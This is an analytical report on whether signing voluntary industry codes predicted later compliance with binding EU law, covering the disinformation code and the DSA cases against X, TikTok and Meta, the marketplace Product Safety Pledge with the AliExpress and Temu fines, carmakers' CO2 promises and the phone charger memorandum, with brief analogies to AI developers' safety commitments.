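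Both companies could join the code without accepting all of it. In January 2025, a month before the conversion, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from every fact-checking commitment in the code. Kent Walker, who later signed Google up to the AI code with reservations, wrote that building fact-checks into search results and YouTube was not appropriate or effective for Google's services. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, compared the measures the large platforms subscribed to at the time with those they had subscribed to in 2022. It found that they had dropped many, with fact-checking among the areas cut most.

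The timing suggests that companies reconsidered their commitments once auditors were about to check them. It is weak evidence of their attitude to the law, because the Act does not require them to use fact-checkers. No finding against Google on advertising archives or researchers' access to data has followed its partial withdrawal.

### The five companies side by side

| Company | Code | Conduct on the matched subjects | Advertising archive (Article 39) | Researchers' data (Article 40(12)) |
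|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Signed, left in May 2023 | Ended free data access in 2023; barred scraping | Breach, fined; under appeal | Breach, fined; under appeal |
| TikTok | Stayed | Incomplete archive, by the Commission's account | Preliminary finding, then binding commitments | Preliminary finding, undecided |
| Meta | Stayed | Closed CrowdTangle in 2024 | No finding | Preliminary finding, undecided |
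| Google | Stayed, dropped fact-checking | No finding on either subject | No finding | No finding |
| Microsoft | Stayed | No finding on either subject | No finding | No finding |

The last column exaggerates the difference between X and the two companies below it, which have not yet paid fines mostly because the Commission got to them later. The Commission took almost 17 months to move from its preliminary findings against X to a decision. At the same pace, it would decide the data access cases against Meta and TikTok in about March 2027.

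The Commission objected to the advertising archives of both X and TikTok, and the two cases ended on the same day. TikTok offered commitments and settled in under seven months, while the Commission fined X, which appealed. Leaving the code may therefore have been a better predictor of how X would deal with a regulator than of whether it would fall short of its obligations. This comparison covers only two companies, though, and TikTok has promised to fight a separate finding, on addictive design, by every available means.

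### How much staying is worth

Two of the four companies that stayed in the code face a preliminary finding on something the code had also asked them to do. Knowing that a company had stayed was therefore not enough to predict whether it would face such a finding.

Companies that stayed in the code look, if anything, slightly worse than those outside it. In January 2024 the Commission asked 17 platforms and search engines the same question about researchers' access to public data. Some belonged to signatories and others, such as Snapchat and Pinterest, did not. By October 2025 four platforms had received preliminary findings on the subject, according to Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. These were evidently X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, all owned by companies that had signed the 2022 code.

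Signing the code did not cause this pattern. Researchers who study elections want data from the networks where people argue about politics, and those networks also had the most reason to join a disinformation code. A shopping site can have equally poor data access and draw few complaints. The pattern reflects both selection and detection bias, so it is a poor basis for judging signatories.

Independent reviews of the signatories' reports have also been critical. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined early reports under the 2022 code and found that the platforms had complied only in part. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reached a similar view of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), which covered the first half of 2024. Because companies broke some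 of their voluntary commitments while remaining signatories, signing alone was weak evidence that a company would comply.

The annual audits may eventually provide more evidence, since they cover both code commitments and legal duties, but for now they are hard to use. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the platforms' risk reports and audits as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and built a tool to search them.

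### How much leaving is worth

Leaving a code is probably more informative about later compliance than never joining. A company may never sign because the code hardly applies to its service, but one that leaves knows the terms, has tried to meet them and accepts bad publicity to get out of them.

Snapchat and Pinterest are roughly comparable to X. Neither signed the 2022 disinformation code, and both are about X's size. X reports 115 million monthly users in the EU, Snapchat 102 million and Pinterest 124 million. The Commission has made no finding against Snapchat or Pinterest, though it opened a case against Snapchat in March 2026 and has sent Pinterest a single request for information. X, which left the code, therefore has a worse record than two companies of similar size that never joined. This fits the claim, but the same difference could arise if the Commission cared more about X because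 politicians and journalists gather there.

Chance is also hard to exclude. Five large companies signed the 2022 code, and one of them has a final decision against it on the matched duties. If that decision had fallen on one of the five at random, there would have been a 20% chance of it falling on X, the company that left. X had also not rejected voluntary codes altogether, since in January 2025 it was among the signatories of the EU's revised code on illegal hate speech (EU Reporter, 2025).

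The strongest rival explanation is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Within weeks the company began selling the blue checkmark, which had previously shown that Twitter had verified an account. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, traces the first breach to that change in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data interface, on which much academic research depended. It also filed a report under the code that month, and Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, publicly criticised the report for lagging behind those of other signatories. Twitter left the code in May.

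After the purchase, while Twitter was still a signatory, it changed the checkmark and began restricting data that the code asked platforms to share. This timing fits the change of owner far better than the idea that leaving the code made X careless. For anyone who already knew about the new owner and his first six months of decisions, the exit added little to a prediction of whether X would comply with Article 40(12).

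Ownership does not explain every failure. Meta closed CrowdTangle under the same management that had signed the code, and TikTok's archive fell short without any comparable upheaval. X's exit from the code could also have had some effect, because it ended reports that gave staff another chance to notice gaps and outsiders another chance to complain about them. But there is no evidence that two more years of reports would have kept X's data open, and Meta's reports did not prevent CrowdTangle's closure.

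Even without inside knowledge of the company, a regulator could still reasonably have treated X's exit from the disinformation code in May 2023 as a reason to examine it early. The same would apply if a large developer withdrew from the EU's general-purpose AI code after a change of management or a cut to its safety staff.

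## Online marketplaces and the Product Safety Pledge

Product safety on online marketplaces allows a clearer comparison between a voluntary code and the law that followed it than disinformation does. A laboratory can test whether a phone charger is safe, but whether a platform has done enough about disinformation is a matter of judgement. In 2018 four marketplaces signed an EU pledge to remove dangerous products quickly. Two EU laws have since made much of the same conduct mandatory for marketplaces, and the Commission has fined one company that signed the pledge and one that did not.

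### What the marketplaces promised

AliExpress, Amazon, eBay and Rakuten France signed the Product Safety Pledge in June 2018. They agreed to remove dangerous products within two working days of an official notice and to act on customer reports within five days, according to The Register's *Amazon, eBay and pals agree to Europe's other GDPR* (2018). ChannelX (2018) listed other commitments, including giving authorities a single point of contact, training sellers in EU safety law and preventing removed listings from reappearing.

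EU law already provided for marketplaces to take down illegal listings after a notice, but did not regulate the procedure in detail. The pledge supplied that detail while legislation was still a threat, so some companies may have signed hoping to avoid a stricter law.

By March 2023 Allegro, bol.com, Cdiscount, eMAG, Etsy, Joom and Wish had joined the pledge, and all eleven members signed a longer version that applied from December 2023. Alibaba (2023), which owns AliExpress, called product safety "a priority" and pointed out that AliExpress had been a founding signatory.

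The European Commission's *Product Safety Pledge +* (2023) keeps the two-day rule. Signatories also promise to look for identical listings within three working days, tell buyers directly about recalls, and act against sellers who repeatedly offer dangerous products. They make a much broader commitment to have a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing safety risks, but the text does not specify what the plan should contain or how well it should work. All the commitments apply only as far as is "reasonably and commercially practicable". They create no legal obligations, and nobody may use them as evidence in legal proceedings.

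Temu and Shein, which sell large volumes of cheap goods from China, were not among the eleven. In spring 2026 the European Commission's *Consumer Protection Pledge*, which now includes the product safety pledge, had 12 signatories. Wish was no longer listed, Miravia and Trendyol had joined, and Temu and Shein were still absent. Temu or Shein could have joined and left between the two lists, but nothing suggests that either did. Neither is known to have publicly refused to sign, as Meta did with the EU's AI code.

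Temu has no general objection to such pledges. The EU's version inspired similar ones in other countries, according to the European Commission's *Safety of products sold online*, and Temu has announced that it signed Canada's. In January 2026 it announced that it had signed Japan's, and in June, a month after the Commission fined it, that it had joined Australia's. Its absence from the EU list is therefore weak evidence about its attitude to voluntary commitments.

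### What the removal rates measure

The Commission has published regular progress reports on the original pledge, the first in July 2019 and the tenth in April 2024 (European Commission, *Progress reports on the implementation of the Product Safety Pledge*, 2023). Petitjean wrote in *First relatively positive assessment of Charter on product safety* that the four signatories removed, within two working days, 87% of the products that authorities had reported to them. One of the four, which Petitjean did not name, had apparently given its sellers no information or training on EU safety law, although it had promised to.

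The rate is even higher under Australia's pledge, which AliExpress has also signed. In one financial year, signatories acted on 98% of the regulator's removal requests within two days, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Product Safety Pledge removes thousands of dangerous items from online marketplaces*.

The EU figures come from the marketplaces themselves. Since the 2023 revision, signatories have sent their numbers to a third party, which combines them before passing them to the Commission. This protects business secrets, but it also means the reports don't show how any particular marketplace performed. A combined rate can hide very poor performance. If one of the four original signatories had received a tenth of the notices and missed the deadline on every one, the total could still have reached 87% if the others met it on about 97% of theirs.

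The 87% figure also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether signing made any difference. That would require knowing how quickly the four companies removed products before 2018, or how quickly other marketplaces did.

The rates cover only a small part of product safety. Under the 2023 version, signatories report on four activities: removing listings after an authority's notice, removing listings after checking public recall sites, finding identical listings, and telling customers about recalls. All four start with a product that somebody has already identified as dangerous, so the figures leave out unsafe products that no authority has flagged. Signatories also provide no figures on their risk plans, repeat offenders or how often removed listings return.

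Two invented marketplaces of equal size show how misleading this can be.

| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe listings | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe listings that authorities report | 500 | 50 |
| Removed within two working days | 490 (98%) | 40 (80%) |
| Unsafe listings still online after two days | 19,510 | 1,960 |

Marketplace A has the better removal rate, but a customer is about ten times as likely to find an unsafe product there. An authority would have to examine products that nobody had reported to learn this.

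After an inspection of products sold online, national authorities sent marketplaces 252 orders and other requests, according to ECC Poland, part of an EU network of consumer advice centres. They received replies to 79% of them, so about a fifth went unanswered. The figure does not show how many products were removed, and it does not separate signatories from other marketplaces.

### Which promises became law

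The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products in the EU. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, noted that it also requires a responsible business established in the EU, which matters most for goods that sellers abroad post directly to customers. Article 22 gives online marketplaces their own duties, several of which closely match the pledge.

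| Promise in the 2023 pledge | Closest binding duty | Do signatories report a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a listing within two working days of an authority's notice | Product safety regulation: act on an authority's order within two working days | Yes |
| Tell buyers directly about recalls | Product safety regulation: notify affected buyers directly | Yes |
| Respond to customers' reports within five working days | Product safety regulation: process them within three working days | No |
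| Give authorities a single contact point and let their software search the site | Product safety regulation: the same | No |
| Act against repeat offenders | Product safety regulation: suspend sellers who frequently offer non-compliant products | No |
| Have a plan for managing safety risks | Digital Services Act: assess and reduce systemic risks (largest platforms only) | No |

The European Commission has called the pledge a "testing ground" for policies that go beyond existing law. As with California's law on AI safety frameworks, legislators turned commitments that leading companies had already made into legal requirements. The founding signatories had six years to practise the two-day rule before it became binding, so they should find it easier to follow than a company that first encountered it in 2024.

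It is hard to check whether they do because the evidence on removal times is scattered across the EU, with national authorities enforcing the regulation and each member state setting its own penalties. The clearest company-by-company record comes from the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises the largest marketplaces directly.

### The cases against AliExpress, Temu and Shein

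The European Commission opened a case against AliExpress in March 2024 and settled much of it on 18 June 2025 by making a set of the company's commitments binding. These include commitments on how users report illegal products, how the company handles complaints, and how it detects products that could harm health or minors (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). On the same day, the Commission reached the preliminary view that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*).

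Just over a year later, the Commission confirmed that view and fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine under the Act up to that point. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the fine on 20 July. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports the Commission's findings that AliExpress had not properly considered whether it had enough staff to check listings and had overestimated how well its detection systems worked. Unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks after detection. Sellers avoided stricter checks by putting products in the wrong category, and stores that AliExpress had penalised for selling illegal goods remained open.

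AliExpress called the decision disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements (*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal, partly because it believes the fine does not reflect its voluntary commitments. If those commitments include the Product Safety Pledge, the argument has an obvious weakness, because the signatories agreed that nobody could use the pledge as evidence in legal proceedings.

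The commitments of June 2025, by contrast, are legally binding, but Jahangir reports that the Commission found they lacked specific, measurable targets and outside verification. The fine also covers conduct up to at least June 2025, so AliExpress's later changes could not undo the breach. The company had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan to correct its failures. The Act then allows two months for an opinion from national regulators and a decision from the Commission, which would put the decision at about 20 December.

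The case against Temu began in October 2024. The Commission fined the company €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. According to ECC Spain's *Brussels fines Temu €200 million for selling illegal products on its platform* (2026), many chargers bought on the site failed basic safety tests, and a significant share of the toys tested posed medium or high risks because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts a child could choke on. Temu had greatly underestimated how often customers would come across such products.

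On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct this and gave the company four months to produce an interim assessment. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its own platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work. Three weeks later the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* also accused Temu of doing too little to reduce the risk.

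In preliminary findings issued in November, the Commission said that Temu asks sellers for test reports on very few products and often doesn't check them, and that sellers can continue through other stores when Temu closes one (The Brussels Times, *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products*, 2026). When it signed Canada's pledge, however, Temu said that sellers must submit required documents before listing products and that repeat offenders face strict penalties. Temu can still contest the Commission's findings.

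| | AliExpress | Temu |
|---|---|---|
| EU pledge | Signed in 2018 and 2023 | Not a signatory |
| Assessing risk | Breach: overestimated its detection systems | Breach: underestimated how often customers meet illegal products |
| Reducing risk | Breach: illegal products stayed up for weeks, penalised stores stayed open | Preliminary finding: few test reports, sellers keep their other stores |
| Fine | €550 million, for both | €200 million, for assessment only |

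AliExpress's larger fine covers two duties, while Temu's covers one, and the Commission also considers how many people a breach affects and how long it lasts. The difference in fines therefore does not mean that AliExpress behaved worse. If the Commission confirms its November findings, the two companies will have broken the same two duties in similar ways.

As of July 2026, the Commission had a formal case open against Shein over illegal products, addictive design and the transparency of the platform's recommendations, but had not fined the company.

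### Narrow promises and broad duties

AliExpress could have answered every official notice within two working days and still broken the Digital Services Act. The two-day rule covers what a marketplace does once an authority has found a dangerous product. The Act also covers dangerous products that nobody has found yet, so the company has to estimate how many there are, work out how they get onto the site and take measures to reduce their number. A small, well-organised team can meet a deadline for notices, but to reduce the overall risk, the company may have to check far more products before they go on sale, which costs money and turns sellers away.

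The Commission criticised AliExpress for relying, in its risk assessment, on a single numerical indicator that did not properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning. PPC Land does not identify the indicator, but the pledge's removal rate would not have measured this properly either.

It is unknown whether AliExpress kept the two-day promise, because its figures are reported only as part of the combined rate. The products that stayed online for weeks after detection may be evidence that it did not, depending on who detected them. AliExpress broke its promise if an authority had sent it a notice about them, but the two-day limit did not apply if only its own systems had flagged them. The case therefore shows that a company can sign the pledge and still fail the broader duty, but it does not prove that a company kept the two-day promise while failing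 that duty.

The pledge also contained broader promises to act against repeat offenders, take measures against the return of removed listings and have a risk plan. The Commission criticised AliExpress's conduct on all three subjects, and the period covered by the fine overlaps with the 2023 pledge by about a year and a half. But a company can keep a promise to "have in place" a plan by writing a poor one. Article 35 of the Act requires measures to be effective, and the Commission can test whether they are. A signatory could therefore have kept even these broader promises to the letter and still broken the law.

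Likewise, a developer that sends the AI Office every document on time under the EU's AI code may still have judged the risks of its models badly.

### How signatories compare with other marketplaces

The few marketplaces large enough for the Digital Services Act's risk duties include two signatories of the pledge, AliExpress and Amazon, and three non-signatories, Temu, Shein and the fashion site Zalando. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had fined one company in each group. This gives no reason to think that signing predicted compliance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

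A marketplace's business model seems to predict compliance better than signing the pledge does. AliExpress, Temu and Shein all rely heavily on cheap goods that sellers ship from China, and the Commission has opened cases against all three. European authorities find it harder to punish sellers outside the EU, and a site that adds listings very quickly needs more staff to check them. AliExpress and Temu both had these problems, regardless of what AliExpress had signed.

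Amazon has not been fined, but that is weak evidence that it complies. *Our commitment to product safety in Europe* describes automated and human checks that remove products from Amazon's catalogue. This is the company's own account, however, and AliExpress also described its risk management as sound. The European Board for Digital Services found in July 2026 that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments had missed.

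Uneven outside attention could also introduce detection bias. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained to the Commission about Temu in 2024, and 17 of its members and other consumer groups sent the same complaint to national authorities, according to BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*. These complaints contributed to the Commission's case, so a marketplace with equally unsafe products but fewer complaints might have escaped investigation.

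The tests that the Commission has described showed that many chargers and toys on Temu were unsafe, and that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Neither result gives a failure rate that can be compared with Amazon's. A fair comparison would require authorities to buy the same types of charger and toy at random from signatories and other marketplaces, test them in the same laboratories and publish the results for each company.

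## Car emissions and phone chargers

The marketplaces' combined figures don't show how each company performed, but evidence on individual companies exists for cars and phone chargers. In both sectors, the industry made a promise to the European Commission, the results were disappointing, and a law later bound the same companies. Emissions figures are available for individual car makers under both the promise and the law, and the type of socket on a phone is easy to check.

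### The car makers' joint promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat, Ford and BMW, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The target was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 g, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The Japanese and Korean makers' associations made matching promises the next year, with a deadline of 2009. The three associations' members together sold about 90% of new cars in the EU.

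The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set out ACEA's commitments. Members were to reach the target "collectively", so no company had its own emissions target. Individual members had only the much easier task of putting models emitting 120 g or less on sale by 2000. The Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside the association's control.

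A joint target gives each company a weak reason to act. Suppose a maker with a tenth of the association's sales spends heavily and cuts its own average by 20 g. The joint average falls by only 2 g, and competitors that spent nothing share the credit. Outsiders also couldn't easily blame a maker that did nothing, because the Commission had agreed with the industry not to publish results by company. The campaign group Transport & Environment disclosed this agreement in *How Clean is Your Car Brand?* (2006), citing an unpublished memo.

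ACEA beat its interim target of 165 to 170 g for 2003, with an average of 163.7 g that year, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). Progress then slowed, and the average in 2008 was 153.4 g. ACEA's members had made about 70% of the promised cut and missed the final target by 13.4 g. The Japanese makers missed theirs by 3.6 g and the Korean makers by 2.8 g.

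The Japanese and Korean associations came closer partly because they had an extra year. In 2009 the recession and government scrappage schemes pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and ACEA's average also fell sharply, to 146.2 g. With a 2009 deadline, ACEA would have missed its target by 6.2 g.

ACEA attributed its slow progress largely to buyers, who wanted bigger and safer cars, and to safety rules that added weight. But added weight explains little of the shortfall in the final years. The average ACEA car gained 29 kg between 2004 and 2008, for which the formula in the later law would allow only 1.3 g of extra emissions. Weight gained before 2004 may explain more. Engines also became more powerful, which suited many buyers, but carmakers chose to design and advertise those engines.

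### A legal target for each maker

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the joint promises with a separate target for each maker. The targets were meant to bring the industry's average down to 130 g by 2015, and makers of heavier cars received more lenient ones:

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

Here M is the average mass of the maker's new cars in kilograms. BMW's group, whose cars averaged 1,572 kg in 2015, had a target of 139.1 g. Renault's group, at 1,247 kg, had a target of 124.3 g. In 2012 only 65% of a maker's cars counted towards its average, but from 2015 all of them did.

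A carmaker that missed its target owed €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 10 g would owe €710 million. Under the old promise it would have owed nothing, and the public might never have learned that it was behind.

Gardner Business Media's *Most European Carmakers Met 2015 CO2 Targets* (2016) reported that the average new car in 2015 emitted 119.5 g in the official test, well below the 130 g target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/2319* (2016) lists the official results by maker, and only Aston Martin and Ferrari were over their targets. Under the law's penalty scale, they owed roughly €35,000 and €411,000 respectively. The Commission did not confirm Volkswagen's results, because the company had reported irregularities in some of its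 cars' official emissions values in November 2015.

### Did the laggards miss the legal target?

Transport & Environment's 2006 report calculated how much each of the 20 best-selling car brands should have cut its emissions by 2005 to be on course for 140 g. The table compares the report's findings for ten of those brands, from before the law, with their official results under it ten years later. Where makers had formed a pool, as the law allowed, the figures on the right are for the whole pool.

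| Brand | Share of the needed cut made by 2005 | Legal target for 2015 | Result in 2015 | Margin below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 140% | 123.9 g | 121.4 g | 2.4 g |
| Citroën | 115% | 124.1 g | 105.7 g | 18.4 g |
| Renault | 100% | 124.3 g | 110.2 g | 14.1 g |
| Ford | 95% | 128.2 g | 118.1 g | 10.0 g |
| Toyota | 76% | 127.4 g | 108.3 g | 19.1 g |
| Honda | 60% | 132.4 g | 131.3 g | 1.0 g |
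| Hyundai | 57% | 128.2 g | 127.3 g | 0.9 g |
| BMW | 40% | 139.1 g | 125.9 g | 13.2 g |
| Volvo | 39% | 145.1 g | 120.7 g | 24.5 g |
| Nissan | 20% | 129.7 g | 113.8 g | 16.0 g |

Fiat had the best record under the promise but only a narrow margin under the law. Nissan, which came last of the 20 brands in 2006, beat its legal target by 16 g. Volvo, which came sixteenth, had the widest margin of the 16 brands with confirmed results. Across those 16, the rank correlation between progress under the promise and margin under the law is 0.03, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Progress under the promise therefore did not help predict how comfortably a maker would meet the law.

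This comparison is a little unfair to some companies. Transport & Environment measured every brand against 140 g, although no brand had promised to reach that figure on its own. BMW started at 216 g in 1997 and would have had to cut its emissions by a third to reach it, while Fiat started at 169 g. The legal targets allowed for weight, which helped BMW and gave Fiat a stricter limit because its cars were light. A company that meets its legal target by 1 g has also complied as fully as one that meets it by a wide margin.

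Exemptions also kept some companies from failing. Makers with modest sales in the EU could obtain special targets. Without them, Jaguar Land Rover would have missed by about 5.5 g, Subaru by 18 g and Suzuki by just over 1 g. Suzuki had also been one of the worst performers under the promise, making only 22% of the needed cut by 2005. If Suzuki and Mazda, which also had a special target, are judged by the ordinary formula, the rank correlation rises to 0.15, which is still weak.

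### Why the makers moved faster

Official emissions fell by about 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2007 and by about 3.5% a year between 2007 and 2015. At the earlier pace, the 2015 average would have been about 145 g, so extra time alone does not explain why the makers met the legal target.

Carmakers introduced fuel-saving ranges such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion during 2008. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) attributes this not only to the approaching law but also to record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The group also called the targets weak in *How clean are Europe’s cars 2012* (2012).

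Honda and Hyundai provide better evidence that companies were responding to the legal limit. Both were above their targets in 2014, and Transport & Environment's *How clean are Europe's cars 2015* (2015) described them as unlikely to meet those targets the following year. Both met them by a gram or less. With only two companies, that could be luck, but it is also what we would expect if they were doing just enough to avoid a fine.

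### Lower in the laboratory than on the road

All these figures come from a laboratory test, and cars emit more on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars' real emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 42% above in 2015. Adjusting the official averages by those percentages shows much less progress by the industry.

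| | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 169.7 g | 119.5 g | −30% |
| Estimated on the road | 185 g | 170 g | −8% |

The road figures are rough because researchers estimate the gap from samples of drivers in a few countries. But even if the gap in 2015 had been only 30%, emissions on the road would have fallen by about 16%, roughly half the official reduction.

A maker could lower its official emissions figure without saving its customers much fuel because the test followed a fixed, gentle driving pattern. The car spent much of the test standing still, so a system that switches the engine off at a stop saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway. Makers could also prepare the test car carefully and use the tolerances the procedure allowed. When the provisional results for 2015 came out, Transport & Environment said makers had achieved the fall in emissions largely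 by "manipulating the outdated tests" (Agence Europe, *EEA announces fall in emissions from new cars in 2015*, 2016).

Much of this was legal, but reporting false values would break the rules, so the Commission wanted national authorities to check Volkswagen's figures before confirming them.

The law also let carmakers adjust their average emissions downward. Each car with very low official emissions counted as more than one car, and makers could claim credit for certain technologies whose savings the test did not capture. Mitsubishi's pool averaged 110.0 g before these adjustments and 103.0 g after. It would have met its target either way, but a company closer to the limit might have needed the adjustments to pass.

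The voluntary promise relied on the same laboratory test, so companies could also have exploited the test before 2009. But under the law, each gram cut in the laboratory could save a maker up to €95 per car, while a gram cut only on the road saved it nothing in penalties. Almost every maker complied with the regulation, but this is much weaker evidence that they lowered emissions from cars in use, as legislators wanted.

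### The charger promise and its adaptor clause

In 2009 phone makers used more than 30 different charging systems. The European Commission asked them for a voluntary commitment to fix this "so as to avoid legislation" (European Commission press release, 2009). Fourteen companies signed the resulting memorandum, including Apple, Nokia, Huawei, Motorola and LG, according to EUbusiness.

Unlike the car makers, each signatory to the European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009) made a promise about its own products. The signatories committed to ensuring that a common charger with a Micro-USB plug could charge their phones. All their new models were to work with it within a year of the technical standards becoming available.

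But a company also complied under Article 4.2.1 if it made available an adaptor between the common charger and its own type of socket. The article didn't require the company to supply the adaptor free or in the box with the phone. Signatories could also depart from the common design if innovation outpaced the memorandum, and they could withdraw at any time.

The drafters included the adaptor clause "in particular in order to accommodate Apple", according to the European Commission briefing note *Meeting Mr Gwenole Cozigou* (2012). Apple's iPhone 5, released in September 2012, had a new connector that the company had designed itself, called Lightning. An adaptor cost about €20. Members of the public and of the European Parliament complained that Apple was ignoring the memorandum, but the Commission replied that Apple complied with it. Officials could only ask Apple to adopt the common socket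 or to include the adaptor with its phones.

Signatories reported that 95% of the new models they introduced in the first half of 2012 offered the common charging capability. A model could comply through an adaptor, so this figure does not show how many had a Micro-USB socket.

Just over three years later, the European Commission described Apple's behaviour much more harshly. In another briefing note, *Meeting between A.I. Peltomäki and B.J. Watrous* (2016), it complained that Apple had "not pursued any steps to adopt the common interface". Both descriptions were accurate, because Apple had kept the promise as written but had not done what the Commission wanted.

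### Apple's objections and the 2018 proposal

The memorandum expired at the end of 2012, but some signatories extended it through letters of intent in 2013 and 2014. DigitalEurope's *FAQs Common Charging Capability for Smartphones* (2020) lists Apple, BlackBerry, Huawei, Samsung and Sony Mobile as signatories of a letter. The Commission then tried to negotiate a successor based on USB-C, a newer connector that most of the industry was adopting.

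Apple argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation. At a February 2016 meeting, according to the European Commission's minutes (2016), the company proposed standardising the other end of the cable, which plugs into the power supply. Customers could then keep the same charger and change only the cable. This would have reduced waste somewhat, but iPhone owners still could not have borrowed most other people's cables. Apple also objected that adaptors affected the quality of its products, although the Commission's officials noted that Apple had supplied adaptors with iPhones in China.

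In March 2018 Apple, Google, Lenovo, LG, Motorola, Samsung and Sony proposed a new agreement, DigitalEurope's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018). They promised that within three years a USB-C connector or cable would be able to charge their new smartphones. But a cable with USB-C at one end and a company's own connector at the other would count, so Apple could have kept Lightning and complied without even offering an adaptor.

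RPA's *Study on the Common Charger 2.0* reports that the Commission refused to endorse the proposal because it did not guarantee that any charger would work with any phone. In January 2020 Maroš Šefčovič, a Commission vice-president, told the European Parliament that the voluntary approach had cut the number of charging systems from more than 30 to three. He estimated that companies' own connectors still made up about 20% of the market, according to the Parliament's record of the debate, *Enotni polnilnik za mobilno radijsko opremo* (2020). The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that Apple was warning at the time that a law would harm innovation and that an abrupt switch would create a huge amount of electronic waste.

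### The law and the USB-C iPhone

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* closed the gap by requiring a USB-C socket on the device itself. The requirement has applied to phones, tablets, cameras and several other products since 28 December 2024, and to laptops since 28 April 2026. An adaptor is no longer enough, and national authorities can act against products that don't comply.

When Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, was asked in October 2022 whether the iPhone would change, he replied, "Obviously, we'll have to comply; we have no choice" (TechSpot, 2022). Apple introduced USB-C with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline.

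Apple kept Lightning on the iPhone for eleven years despite repeated requests from the Commission, and Joswiak gave the law as the reason for switching to USB-C. Apple might have switched eventually without the law, since it was already moving its laptops to USB-C by 2016. It relied on the adaptor clause for as long as the voluntary memorandum lasted, then complied early with the directive, which had no such clause. Its conduct under the memorandum would therefore have been a misleading guide to its compliance with the directive.

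Apple's argument about innovation was partly right, however. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Will Comply With IPhone USB-C Charger Law, Exec Says* (2022), Joswiak recalled that the EU had once wanted Apple to adopt Micro-USB. By 2020 phone makers were abandoning that connector for USB-C. A strict law in 2009 could have tied the industry to a connector it soon wanted to replace, unless legislators had updated the law quickly. The exceptions in the memorandum therefore served a legitimate purpose as well as Apple's convenience.

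### Signatures or terms

The two promises failed in different ways.

| | Cars | Chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Who was answerable | Each association as a whole | Each signatory |
| Main weakness | No target for any one maker | An adaptor counted as compliance |
| Could outsiders check a company? | With difficulty, as official reports left out company results | Yes, by looking at the phone |
| Result of the promise | All three associations missed the target | Apple complied but kept its own connector |
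| What the law changed | A target and possible fine for each maker | A compulsory socket on each device |
| Result of the law | Nearly all makers passed the laboratory test | Apple adopted USB-C |

Most companies that signed the first charger memorandum adopted Micro-USB, but Apple, which had also signed, relied on the adaptor clause. According to DigitalEurope's 2018 proposal, many manufacturers that had never signed the memorandum also adopted compliant chargers. Some non-signatories therefore did more of what the Commission wanted than Apple did. Micro-USB was already widely used, so these manufacturers may have found it cheaper or more convenient than a connector of their own.

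Almost every large carmaker belonged to an association that had made the promise, so there is no comparable group of outsiders for testing whether signatories comply more often than others. But the same companies missed a joint target that carried no fine and then met individual targets that did. Their earlier commitment had not changed, so it cannot explain the difference. The new terms are the most plausible main explanation, although fuel prices, taxes and better technology also contributed.

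More precise rules did not always produce the intended result. Car makers met the limits in the laboratory, but emissions on the road fell much less. The charger directive is harder to satisfy in this way, because a phone either has a USB-C socket or it doesn't. But a common socket does not guarantee less waste, because sellers must offer devices without a charger but may still sell the two together. The European Parliament's *Radio Equipment Directive* (2022) requires the Commission to report on the effects of that choice by 28 December 2026.

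In 2009, the adaptor clause was a better guide than the list of signatories to whether the iPhone would get a Micro-USB socket. The "marginal-risk" clauses in some AI developers' safety frameworks deserve the same attention, because a company could use one to release a riskier model and still follow its own framework.

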